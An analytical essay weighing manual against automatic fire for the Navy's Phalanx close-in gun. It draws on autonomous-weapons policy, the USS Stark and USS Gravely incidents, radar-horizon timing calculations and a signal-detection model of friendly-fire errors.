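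Scharre gives the US Navy's submarine safety programme as a more encouraging case. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme of checks on design, materials and construction, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that other parts of the military, or other countries, could match that record with autonomous weapons.

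### The limits of a human check

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report by UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, argues that pairing people with machines would not be enough on its own to prevent unintended harm. A human check is a form of redundancy, like a skydiver's reserve parachute. But adding a safeguard also adds parts that can interact in unexpected ways, and people may take more risks because they count on it.

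UNIDIR uses the term "substitution myth" for the belief that automation simply takes over a person's work. Automation usually changes the work, and can make it harder. A machine is most likely to surprise its operator when it acts without an immediate instruction, it gives little indication of what it will do next, and the operator misunderstands how it works. Operators are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the usual checks. They look for evidence that confirms what they already believe and overestimate how well they understand their equipment.

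Manual mode removes the first of those conditions, since the gun doesn't fire until someone orders it to, but it does less about the others. A "recommend fire" indication doesn't by itself show the operator why the contact passed the test, and an operator who has seen a hundred correct recommendations has little reason to doubt the next. UNIDIR warns that people in such positions may become "designated scapegoats" for systems they cannot reasonably understand or control.

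The paper draws on a meeting of experts, which Scharre attended, and on accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, but it gives no failure rates for weapons. Much of it concerns machine learning, whose workings even the operators cannot fully follow, whereas published accounts of Phalanx describe fixed rules. UNIDIR also mentions close-in air defence as a very constrained setting where machines already make some targeting decisions. Its criticism of the human check is therefore strongest where it concerns people's habits, which persist in automatic mode. UNIDIR concludes that governments must set limits on where and how they use such weapons.

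### What a person can know

An operator helps most by knowing things the gun's radars cannot measure, such as flight schedules, radio calls and the political situation. For example, the operator may know that a ceasefire was agreed an hour earlier.

Scharre's best-known example comes from nuclear warning. In September 1983 a Soviet computer system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five, and reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered a false alarm in the satellite system. But Soviet commanders had minutes to respond, much longer than close-in defence allows.

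During the 1999 Kosovo war, an American aircrew was steering a guided weapon towards a supposed radar site in Serbia when, 12 seconds before impact, the picture from its camera cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. This suggests that a trained person with a good view of the target can sometimes recognise a mistake and act on it within about nine seconds. However, the decision was easier than a gun operator's because missing the target put nobody on the crew's own side in immediate danger.

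Scharre's closest example is C-RAM, the land version of the Phalanx gun. Its software marks off sectors around friendly aircraft where the gun must not fire. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot. So a human check is workable on this gun, at least against rockets and mortar shells. Scharre takes his account of the operator's role from a single C-RAM operator, and he gives no figures for how often operators refused a shot or approved one too late.

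Outside knowledge can also fail to prevent an accident. Perrow describes how two American fighters shot down two helicopters carrying UN peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and there had been no enemy action in the area for a year. The fighters challenged them by radio and flew past to look at them before firing. Manual mode relies on flight schedules, radio calls and a direct view of the target, but together these did not prevent the shooting. Perrow attributes this one failure in more than 1,000 sorties to many small mistakes, faulty assumptions and poorly matched organisations.

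### A short-range gun on a crewed ship

The best reply to Scharre is that his argument is strongest against weapons that roam. An attack drone may search for targets far from its operators and lose contact with them. Phalanx stays on its ship, fires only at what comes within a few kilometres and empties its magazine in about 21 seconds of firing. Its crew can reach the mount and disable it by hand. This makes N small in the calculation above, because few friendly aircraft are likely to come within range before the crew notices that the gun has shot one down.

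Scharre largely accepts this. He still rates supervised automatic weapons as riskier than those that wait for human approval, and warns that they could carry out several unintended engagements before anyone reacted. But he considers them clearly valuable against saturation attacks, and notes that at least 30 countries have them and that militaries use them narrowly, against objects and not people, with operators on site. In a footnote, he compares the operator's position in a saturation attack to fast chess, where a human partner with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move adds nothing to a chess computer and may introduce errors.

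The reply answers the fear that a gun will keep firing out of control well. It is weaker near a carrier, where several jets may return close together and neighbouring ships may share the same fault. It would fail for a gun on an uncrewed vessel, because the supervisor would depend on a remote link, and a single fault or cyberattack could both start the firing and block the order to stop.

Even on a crewed ship, short range and a small magazine limit how often the gun can fire at the wrong target, but they don't prevent the first such shot, and a single burst can kill a pilot. For Phalanx, the case for manual mode therefore depends mainly on q, the chance that an operator recognises the first friendly aircraft in time and holds fire. That chance is probably high on a quiet day with a known flight schedule, and much lower during a missile attack.

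## The case for automatic fire within set limits

Operators judge best when no attack is under way, so supporters of a middle position want people to decide in advance when the gun may fire by itself, in which directions and at what kinds of target. Someone at the panel can stop the gun, but it does not need approval for each engagement.

### Deciding ahead of time

In manual mode the operator has a few seconds to decide whether a contact is a missile. A captain who sets limits on automatic fire decides hours earlier whether anything friendly could approach, for example, low and fast from the north-west between two and four that afternoon. The captain can take half an hour to check the flight schedule, call the carrier and ask a second officer. If nothing friendly could, a contact that fits that description during those hours is very probably hostile, and the gun can fire at once. The ship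 keeps the speed of automatic fire while using information that people have and radar cannot measure, such as flight schedules.

Automatic fire within set limits fits CNA's finding that many mistaken attacks have causes well before anyone decides to fire. It is also close to official American policy, which requires "human judgment". The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that this means decisions about "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", not manual control of the weapon. After those decisions, the weapon may operate autonomously.

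Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, likewise expects people's work to shift towards planning and analysis. Hall, a retired Air Force colonel who worked as an analyst for the US Joint Staff, names Phalanx and C-RAM as existing autonomous defences. He says their record suggests a need for safeguards against friendly fire, firing too early and unintended escalation, but cites no incidents to support this.

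Limits may also make captains more willing to use the gun. Hall warns that forces will not use a weapon they distrust, and distrust may be why USS Stark's Phalanx was in standby. A captain has less reason to leave the gun in standby if it can be kept from firing where friendly aircraft will be. A limited automatic mode may therefore stop more missiles than an unlimited one that crews are afraid to switch on.

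### Six limits and what they cost

Each limit prevents some wrongful engagements and lets some real threats through. The costs can be estimated roughly from how the gun works.

Keeping the gun in manual mode and switching to automatic only on warning of an attack protects friendly aircraft for most of a deployment. If warnings cover 5 per cent of the time and friendly flights are spread evenly, 95 per cent of flights take place while the gun is in manual mode. The drawback is that this rule lets through some surprise attacks that automatic fire would have stopped. Their share of all the attacks that automatic fire would have stopped is (1 − w) × m, where w is the share of attacks that come with warning and m is the share of the others in which a manual operator fires too late. With w = 0.8 and m = 0.5, that is one in ten. These figures are illustrative, and an even spread of flights is optimistic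 near a carrier. If the gun waits in standby, as on Stark, m is close to 1.

Blocked firing sectors keep the gun from firing towards a friendly ship or a flight path. A ship 150 m long, lying broadside 2 km away, takes up about 4 degrees of the horizon. With a margin of 5 degrees on each side, the blocked sector is 14 degrees wide, or about a twentieth of the 300 degrees a Phalanx mount can cover. The mount will not fire at a missile that arrives through this sector, and an enemy who knows where the friendly ship is can aim missiles through it. The sector also has to move with the friendly ship, because a ship crossing at 15 knots leaves the 5-degree margin in about 23 seconds.

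**Speed and heading limits.** A minimum speed high enough to exclude helicopters also excludes slower drones. This can be worse than returning to manual mode, because a contact below the minimum fails the threat test, so the panel gives no recommendation and the crew has to find the drone on camera or by eye. Raising the minimum further to protect jets would exclude many cruise missiles, which fly at similar speeds. A tight heading limit protects passing aircraft but may exclude a missile that weaves or turns in late.

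**Clearing the airspace of friendly traffic** removes the aircraft that the gun might mistake for a missile. The gun's maximum range is about 5.5 km, so the cleared circle covers about 95 km². Most aircraft can fly around it, but a carrier's jets have to land inside it. Clearing the circle also keeps out fighters that might have chased a drone into it, so the gun has to deal with the drone without their help. If a friendly aircraft strays in, the crew has to switch to manual mode, and a missile that arrives during those minutes of manual control may get through.

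A stop control within reach lets the supervisor cut short a burst at a friendly aircraft and prevent the next one. The gun fires 75 rounds a second, so a control across the room would take too long to reach. But the supervisor might also mistakenly stop the gun from firing at a real missile. If the supervisor interrupts the fire when a missile flying at 300 m/s is 500 m away, and lets the gun resume one second later, the missile will be 200 m away. That is already inside the 210 m at which the original specification required Phalanx to have stopped it.

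An abort rule for exercises might require the crew to cease fire as soon as the target drone is hit or another ship enters the danger area. It would address accidents like the one in 1989, when a falling drone met the system's criteria for a threat again. Of these limits, this one weakens the ship's defence least, because nobody is attacking the ship in an exercise. But it could weaken the defence against a real attack if crews get used to stopping after the first hit, because a damaged missile may still reach the ship.

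The limits suit a ship sailing alone with good warning of fast missiles. They have the greatest drawbacks when a ship near a carrier faces slow drones, because the drones resemble friendly aircraft, which have to fly close to the ship.

### Directive 3000.09

The American exemption from senior review comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose current text took effect on 25 January 2023. The exemption covers "operator-supervised" weapons that defend against time-critical or saturation attacks. The directive's glossary defines neither kind of attack, which leaves open how short the response time must be for an attack to count as time-critical.

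Under the glossary's definition of supervision, operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A crew can clearly stop Phalanx before it empties its magazine, but it is much less clear that anyone can stop the first burst before it kills a pilot. If one pilot's death is an unacceptable level of damage, automatic mode meets the definition only when other limits already keep friendly aircraft away.

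Under the directive, a weapon in automatic mode is still autonomous even when its limits are tight. A weapon is semi-autonomous when an operator selects each target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Even a particular model of aircraft is too general to count as a specific group. A captain who authorises fire at anything fast and incoming is choosing a class of targets rather than a specific group.

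Exempt weapons still require testing, legal review and operator training. Their controls must show which actions are the operator's and which are the system's, report the system's status, and give clear steps for switching functions on and off. Commanders may not use the weapons outside the exemption without specific approval. The exemption removes a check by senior officials that, among other things, the design and planned use take account of risks to "non-targets", which would include friendly aircraft.

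The 2023 text also widened the exemption. In 2012 the Department of Defense limited it to the defence of crewed bases and the onboard defence of crewed platforms. It now also covers networked defence, where the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, for which the attack need not be time-critical or saturating. The exemption therefore no longer requires a crew on hand to disable the mount.

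One part of the directive's approach to risk is sensible. It states that reducing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." The aim is to keep unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, but the directive gives no number for that level.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 text, but there was no sign of one by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The memorandum also calls for a yearly review. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it "as needed". It does not specify how quickly, and the hard part with a close-in gun is correcting it in time.

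Senator Gallego's letter defends the limits on which the middle position relies. He credits the directive with confining weapons to a set area and ensuring that people can stop them, and he warns that weaker safeguards risk friendly fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a draft Senate bill would regulate autonomous weapons, while the House version would require the Pentagon to update the directive. It is uncertain whether the full Congress will pass the proposed rules.

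### The Red Cross and the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report sets out elements for a future agreement but doesn't decide whether that agreement should be legally binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked the treaty's November review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

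About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports. The conference ended on 21 November without adopting any. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Navies therefore face no new international rule on close-in weapons for now, although existing humanitarian law still applies.

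The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. A close-in gun that fires at missiles by a fixed rule would probably be restricted rather than banned, though there is some doubt about its predictability. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. A captain who puts Phalanx in automatic mode doesn't know which contact it will engage either, but does know that the target will be within a few kilometres and moving in a certain way. Blocked sectors and limits on target speed narrow the uncertainty further, so automatic fire within set limits is fairly close to what the Red Cross asks for.

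The Red Cross's main legal concern is protecting civilians, so a rule that satisfied it might not prevent all accidents. A rule that kept the gun from firing at airliners, for example, could still leave a navy's own pilots at risk.

### When the limits go out of date

People who favour wider use of automatic fire object that the limits fail when the ship most needs the gun. An enemy can attack without warning, send slow drones, or follow the route that returning jets use. This is a fair objection, especially to limits that an enemy can discover by watching. A navy can vary its sectors and routes, but it can do little to hide that it flies helicopters.

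Those who favour manual mode object that limits set at noon may be wrong by two o'clock, because a jet has come back early with engine trouble or another ship has changed course. The gun cannot detect that its limits are out of date. Hall observes that machines lack the common sense and general frame of reference that people use to judge faulty data, and an outdated limit is faulty data. The supervisor must therefore catch the mistake, but automation bias may make the supervision nominal. John Hawley, who studied the Patriot system for the US Army, would accept such supervision only under certain conditions. Just Security adds that people routinely confuse "operator-supervised" weapons with other kinds, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy them.

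The best reply is that the supervisor should watch the assumptions behind the limits as well as the contacts on the screen. A change to the flight schedule often becomes known minutes before the aircraft arrives, which is enough time to switch the gun to manual mode. But the limits stay out of date until the news reaches the person at the gun's control panel. If something relevant changes once an hour and the news takes three minutes to arrive, the limits are out of date 5 per cent of the time. Around a busy carrier, with a change every ten minutes, the same delay raises that to 30 per cent.

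## Whether a person has time to decide

A captain who sets limits on automatic fire makes the important decisions hours before an attack. In manual mode, a person must make the final decision on whether to fire after the ship's sensors detect the missile and before it reaches the ship.

### From the horizon to the hull

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a missile flying just above the sea until it is quite close. The distance d, in kilometres, at which a radar first has a clear line to it is about

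d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. The formula follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Seen from a height h above a sphere of radius R, the horizon lies about √(2Rh) away. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the earth's radius as a third larger than it is, about 8,500 km. For a height of one metre, that gives 4.12 km.

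A radar antenna 15 m above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 m when it is about 25 km away. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile hits the ship 84 seconds later. At 900 m/s, it takes 28 seconds. If the missile flies at 2 m instead, the ship has 11 fewer seconds against the slower missile and 4 fewer against the faster one. Raising the antenna to 30 m adds 22 seconds against the slower missile and 7 against the faster one.

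Isegoria's blog post *They both fly low and move fast* quotes the US Navy as saying that low-flying hypersonic missiles may leave as little as 10 seconds between the radar horizon and impact. By the same formula, a missile at Mach 6 to 9, the speed the post gives for Russia's Zircon, covers 25 km in about 8 to 12 seconds, so the figure is plausible. It would cross the last 2 km in a second or less, probably too fast for a gun in either mode.

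All these times assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it rises above the horizon. Whitely, writing for the Johns Hopkins laboratory that advised the Navy on Phalanx's radar, notes that echoes from land and unusual atmospheric conditions make detection harder near a coast. He expects ships there to rely on automation to select and fire their weapons.

### The gun's own window

The ship's main radar may detect a missile at 25 km, but a Phalanx mount working by itself doesn't start until the missile is much closer. According to common public accounts, it hands the target to its tracking radar at about 8 km and opens fire at about 2 km. NavWeaps and Naval Gazing give other distances, so the table below covers all three pairs.

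The last column of the table shows how long an operator can wait after the missile reaches the firing distance and still save the ship. This assumes that the gun must fire for three seconds and that the last useful rounds must hit the missile at least 210 m from the ship.

| Start of tracking and firing distance | Missile speed | Time between the two | Firing distance to impact | Longest delay for an order |
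|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 km and 2 km (common public figures) | 300 m/s | 20 s | 6.7 s | 2.8 s |
| | 900 m/s | 6.7 s | 2.2 s | none |
| 9 km and 3.6 km (NavWeaps) | 300 m/s | 18 s | 12 s | 8.1 s |
| | 900 m/s | 6 s | 4 s | 0.6 s |
| 5.5 km and 1.8 km (Naval Gazing) | 300 m/s | 12 s | 6 s | 2.1 s |
| | 900 m/s | 4.1 s | 2 s | none |

"None" means that the gun would run out of time even in automatic mode. The result is sensitive to the assumed three seconds of fire. A burst of 100 rounds takes 1.3 seconds at the current rate of fire. If that is enough, the longest delay rises to 4.4 seconds in the first row and becomes half a second against the faster missile.

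The ammunition's speed and range provide a check on the firing distances. NavWeaps lists a muzzle velocity of 1,113 m/s and a maximum effective range of 1,490 m for the older Mk 149 round. Because the missile keeps approaching while the rounds are in flight, the gun has to open fire before the missile comes within that range. Ignoring air drag, rounds will meet a 300 m/s missile at 1,490 m if the gun fires when it is 1.9 km away, or a 900 m/s missile if the gun fires when it is 2.7 km away. The 1.9 km result is close to the common figure of 2 km for a subsonic missile. If the gun fired at 3.6 km, the first rounds would meet the 300 m/s missile 2.8 km out, nearly twice the effective range, so the 8.1 seconds in the table are probably too generous for that ammunition. The newer Mk 244 round has a longer range, but NavWeaps doesn't give a figure for it.

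The 210 m safety distance may be too short for a fast missile. Naval Gazing (2021) presumes that the designers chose it for subsonic missiles, and notes that faster ones have made debris a growing problem. A longer distance would shorten every delay in the last column.

The operator's time also depends on when the panel shows "recommend fire". If the indication appears only at the firing distance, the operator has only the time in the last column. The Navy's training text suggests that it appears as soon as the system identifies the contact as a threat. If that happens when tracking starts, the operator has between 14 and 26 seconds against a subsonic missile, depending on which ranges are right, but less than 7 seconds against a supersonic one.

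### How long people take

No public trial appears to have measured how long Phalanx operators take to order fire after the system recommends it. Most people take about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on, so an operator who has already decided to accept the recommendation could fire well within 2.8 seconds. But manual mode prevents accidents only if the operator can check the contact against outside information, which an operator firing that way doesn't do and which takes longer than pressing a button.

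Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* uses a worked example that assumes a reaction time of 10 seconds for a ship launching a defensive missile, including delays in both the equipment and the crew. An incoming missile at Mach 1 covers 3.43 km in that time. The American aircrew over Serbia took a similar time, about nine seconds, to recognise a church and steer their weapon away, but they were already watching a picture of the target.

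Crews who are not ready take much longer to respond. As Iraqi missiles approached USS Stark in 1987, a sailor needed about 45 seconds to go out on deck and arm the launchers for chaff, metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. According to Pentagon timings in the Los Angeles Times (1987), 37 seconds passed between the ship's first and second radio warnings to the Iraqi pilot.

If a decision takes T seconds, the crew has to begin it when the missile's distance equals the firing distance plus the missile's speed × T. With a firing distance of 2 km, a 10-second decision has to begin at 5 km for the subsonic missile and at 11 km for the supersonic one. Phalanx's own radars would detect the subsonic missile early enough, but the supersonic missile would hit the ship 8.9 seconds after the handover at 8 km, before the operator had finished deciding. A 30-second decision would have to begin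 at 11 km for the subsonic missile and at 29 km for the supersonic one, which is beyond the radar horizon.

### Which attacks leave time for an order

A person usually has time to decide when the threat is a single subsonic missile. If the ship's main radar detects the missile at the horizon, the crew has 77 seconds before it comes within 2 km. That is enough time to look at another console, ask the carrier whether a jet is due and give the order to fire. Even if the gun's own radar is the first to detect it, the crew has about 20 seconds.

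A supersonic missile takes 26 seconds to travel from the horizon to 2 km away. A person can decide within that time only if the main radar detects the missile promptly and someone passes the warning to the gun's panel at once. An operator who depends on the gun's own radars has almost no chance of both checking the target and firing in time.

A slow missile detected late can leave as little time to decide as a fast one. If land echoes hide a 300 m/s missile until it is 4 km away, it reaches the firing distance in less than 7 seconds, the same time as a 900 m/s missile that the gun starts tracking at 8 km. Rules that allow automatic fire only against supersonic targets would not cover the slower missile.

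In a saturation attack, the advantage of automatic fire depends on how far away the gun can start hitting missiles. If it starts at 3.6 km, it has about 11 seconds to fire effectively at subsonic missiles. If several arrive together and each takes three seconds to destroy, automatic mode stops three, while an operator who needs four seconds to judge each one stops two. If the gun starts at 2 km, it has less than 6 seconds, enough to stop only one missile in automatic mode. An operator who takes two seconds to decide will also stop one, but an operator who takes four will stop none. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* concludes from the gun's short range that ships need layered defences against salvos of fast missiles.

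Early warning can give a crew minutes more to decide. A crew that watches an aircraft approach on an attack course can identify it, warn it by radio and put the gun in manual or automatic mode before the aircraft launches a weapon, as the crew of USS Stark had the opportunity to do.

### USS Stark

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain and theorist of naval tactics, studied past missile attacks on ships. According to War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning*, he found that warships that put up no defence had a 68 per cent chance of being hit, against 26 per cent for those with a credible defence. The comparison includes every kind of defence and doesn't separate manual from automatic fire. Ships that failed to respond may also have faced attacks that were harder to detect. Still, the gap suggests that failing to fire at an incoming missile, as Stark did, is very dangerous.

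On 17 May 1987 the frigate was patrolling international waters in the central Persian Gulf. The United States was not a party to the war between Iraq and Iran. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's 1988 analysis, *Stark Report*, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 missions of the same type in nine months and struck 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. Crews had grown used to these flights. The fullest account is the report of the Navy's formal inquiry under Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, released in redacted form (U.S. Navy, 2018), which gives local times to the nearest minute.

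At about 20:15 the captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the Combat Information Center, to closely watch an Iraqi jet that a radar aircraft was tracking. At 20:50 the sailor who operated the Phalanx left the room to use the toilet. A senior technician had given him permission, but nobody told the tactical action officer. At 21:03, with the jet 43 nautical miles (80 km) away, a radar operator asked to send it the standard warning, and the tactical action officer answered, "No, wait".

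The jet turned towards the ship at 21:05, from about 60 km away, and at first nobody noticed. At 21:07 it launched its first Exocet, a French-built missile that flies just above the sea at slightly less than the speed of sound. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, but the first report described it as a surface contact. In the same minute the tactical action officer noticed the turn. He sent for the captain, whom nobody could find, and told an ensign to take over the weapons console, but the executive officer, the ship's second in command, was sitting there and had to get up first.

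The jet launched a second missile at 21:08, while the ship's crew was asking it by radio to identify itself. At 21:09 a lookout called "missile inbound". The call reached the bridge and a sailor handling the telephone in the Combat Information Center, but not the tactical action officer. The first missile hit within that minute and the second 20 to 30 seconds later, killing 37 sailors.

The crew had longer to act than Brindel described, though it may not have seemed so to him. He told reporters that there had been "only a few seconds" after the lookout saw the missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the first launch at 22.5 nautical miles, or about 42 km. At 300 m/s, the missile would have taken about 2 minutes 20 seconds to reach the ship. Early Pentagon statements put the launch at only 11 to 12 miles, which would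 have left little more than a minute. Even that is enough time to switch a gun to another mode if someone is at the panel.

Stark's crew spent most of the time they had noticing the danger, finding people and passing messages, and they never reached the point of deciding whether to fire the gun. The attack is therefore a poor example of a missile too fast for a person to judge.

Accounts differ on how the Phalanx was set. Brindel said he normally kept it in manual mode, because in automatic mode it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, and that the crew was switching it to automatic when the missile hit. The U.S. Navy inquiry found that the gun was in standby throughout the attack and that nobody switched it even to manual mode. The U.S. Naval Institute says the crew put it in standby only at 21:08. The inquiry is the most reliable of the three, since it took formal testimony from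 the crew and examined the equipment. Its finding would also explain why the gun gave no alarm. An unnamed official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* that the gun should have alerted the crew even in manual mode.

The difference matters because a gun in standby cannot fire. With the gun in manual mode, an operator at the panel could plausibly have ordered fire in time against a subsonic missile, especially if the lookout's report had got through. The attack is therefore mainly evidence against leaving a gun in standby. It also gives some support to automatic over manual mode, because an automatic gun would not have needed the operator, who had been away for 19 minutes. Brindel's worry about harmless aircraft might also have had a simpler remedy. An industry source told the newspaper that a crew could set the system, in any mode, to look only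 for objects moving at missile speed.

### Would automatic mode have stopped both missiles?

An unnamed official told the Los Angeles Times that the Stark's Phalanx gun would have worked if the crew had "flipped the switch to automatic", though perhaps not in all modes. The U.S. Naval Institute thinks it might have worked if the ship had also turned broadside. The inquiry concluded that the combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship before the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. But that system also included longer-range missiles, a larger gun and decoys, so the conclusion doesn't show whether the Phalanx could have defended the ship alone. The Navy redacted the inquiry's detailed opinions, which might have answered the question.

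The second missile was 20 to 30 seconds, or 6 to 9 km, behind the first, so the gun could have finished engaging the first before it had to fire at the second.

The Phalanx on this class of frigate stands near the stern and faces aft. If it can turn 150 degrees to either side, it has a 60-degree blind sector over the bow, from 330 to 30 degrees relative to the ship's heading. The missiles approached Stark at about 330 degrees, on the edge of that sector. A 20-degree turn to starboard would have brought them clearly into the Phalanx's view, but the ship held its course until the second missile hit.

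The gun might also have failed to detect the missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Frigate Reportedly Failed Exocet Test* cites unnamed officials on an exercise in the Caribbean that same month. A frigate of Stark's class faced drones simulating Exocets, and one source said that only its Phalanx radar had failed to detect them. If Stark's gun had the same weakness, automatic mode would have made no difference.

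The Stark's own gun had intermittently failed one of its tests, and technicians later found a wrongly connected wire in the circuit that measures the barrels' elevation. Brindel knew of the problem but had not reported it, because his combat systems officer had told him that the gun still worked in an emergency setting and that the suspected part was on order. The crew had last fired the gun for calibration eight weeks earlier, and the next calibration was overdue. The U.S. Naval Institute found no evidence that any of these problems had disabled the gun. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* reports that Brindel later blamed faulty radars and electronics for the failure to defend the ship, a claim that contradicts the inquiry.

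If the ship had turned and the gun had an independent 70 per cent chance of stopping each missile, it would have stopped both 49 per cent of the time and at least one 91 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent is only an illustration. A blind radar or a bad wire would have spoiled both engagements, and such shared faults would lower the chance of stopping at least one.

Stopping one missile would probably have saved some of the crew but not all. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes the casualties to the second missile, whose warhead exploded, but the inquiry's evidence suggests that both missiles caused them. The inquiry found that the first missile, a dud, did more damage because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship, and that three of the dead appeared to have died from its heat or flames.

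Automatic mode would therefore have given Stark a real chance that it did not have in standby, if the ship had also turned. On the ship's actual course, the gun may not have been able to aim at the missiles.

### USS Gravely

The destroyer USS Gravely was in a very different state of readiness on 30 January 2024, when American ships had been fighting off Houthi attacks for more than three months. According to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, US Navy ships and aircraft had shot down at least 68 drones and 19 anti-ship missiles since October. Destroyers had usually intercepted the missiles at eight miles or more, and the Gravely was reportedly the first to need its Phalanx.

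Military Times reported that the gun shot the missile down within a nautical mile (1.85 km) of the ship. The missile's speed is not public, but at 300 m/s it would have been about 6 seconds from impact. An interception at eight miles would have left more than 40 seconds. Gravely carries only one Phalanx mount, so no second gun could have taken over if the first had jammed or run out of ammunition.

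The gun's firing mode is still not public. A defence official cited operational security when The War Zone asked how the ship had shot the missile down. The distance doesn't show whether a person ordered the gun to fire. An operator has about two to eight seconds to order fire at a single subsonic missile (see the table above), and a crew expecting an attack might have followed the missile for a minute before that, but the reports are equally consistent with automatic mode. The Gravely incident does show that the gun can save a ship at that distance.

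The Navy may well have the data to show which mode the ship used. *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) describes how crews send specialists an account of each engagement, along with data from radars, sensors and combat systems, and the specialists recommend changes to tactics and software. The Navy has not published timings or firing modes from that work. No timings appear to be public for any close-in engagement from 2025 or 2026 either.

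## Whether people or machines misidentify more often

A crew can mistake a friendly jet for a missile even with a full minute to decide, and a computer applying a fixed rule can do the same in a fraction of a second. The number of mistakes doesn't show which is better at telling friendly aircraft from missiles, because it also depends on how readily each fires when the evidence is unclear.

### The firing threshold

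Suppose every contact near a ship gets a score for how closely it resembles a missile, based on its speed, height, heading and anything else the crew or the computer knows. Missiles usually score high and friendly aircraft low, but the scores overlap. A friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship may score higher than a slow missile. The ship fires at every contact that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold means the ship fails to fire at fewer missiles but hits more friendly aircraft, and raising it does the opposite. A sailor who decides by eye also uses a threshold, even if it is unwritten.

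Signal detection theory quantifies both kinds of misidentification. In its simplest form, the scores of friendly aircraft follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of missiles follow one centred on d, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance d measures how well the available information separates the two groups. If the ship fires at anything that scores above a threshold c, it fires at a share Φ(−c) of friendly aircraft and fails to fire at a share Φ(c − d) of missiles, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

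| Quality of information (d) | Threshold (c) | Friendly aircraft fired at | Missiles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 16% | 2% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2% | 16% |

These percentages are higher than any navy would accept and are meant only to show the pattern. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, unless better information is available, which can reduce both. A fair comparison of people and machines would therefore require giving both the same information, adjusting both until they missed the same share of missiles, and then counting the friendly aircraft each fired at. No navy appears to have published such a comparison for a close-in gun.

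The best threshold also depends on the traffic. If both errors cost the same and r friendly aircraft come by for every missile, the total number of errors is lowest at

c = d/2 + ln(r)/d,

the score at which a contact is equally likely to be either. With d = 2 and one friendly aircraft per missile, c is 1. With a hundred friendly aircraft per missile, c rises to 3.3. The ship then fires at about one friendly aircraft in 2,000 and misses nine missiles in ten. When information is poor and nearly all traffic is friendly, the rule with the fewest errors hardly ever fires, which is close to what a crew achieves by leaving the gun in standby. A missed missile usually costs more lives than a lost jet, so the right threshold is lower than this, but it still ought to rise and fall with the traffic.

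A wrongful engagement can therefore come from poor information, poor judgement or a badly set threshold. Information is poor when the sensors and radios make a friend look like an enemy. Judgement is poor when the evidence points to a friend and someone fires anyway. The threshold is wrong when the crew or the computer follows its rule correctly, but the rule allows firing too readily for the traffic around the ship. A crew that misreads its sensors would gain little from new ones, and more training would do little to correct a bad rule.

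### Two aircraft towing targets

Phalanx guns have shot down friendly aircraft at least twice, both times during exercises in which the aircraft was towing the gun's practice target. Such exercises are difficult for a weapon that identifies threats by their motion, because the target has the same speed and heading as the aircraft pulling it, and no limit on either can separate them. The two differ in height and in position along the cable, but the aircraft arrives first, so someone has to keep the gun from firing until the aircraft is clear.

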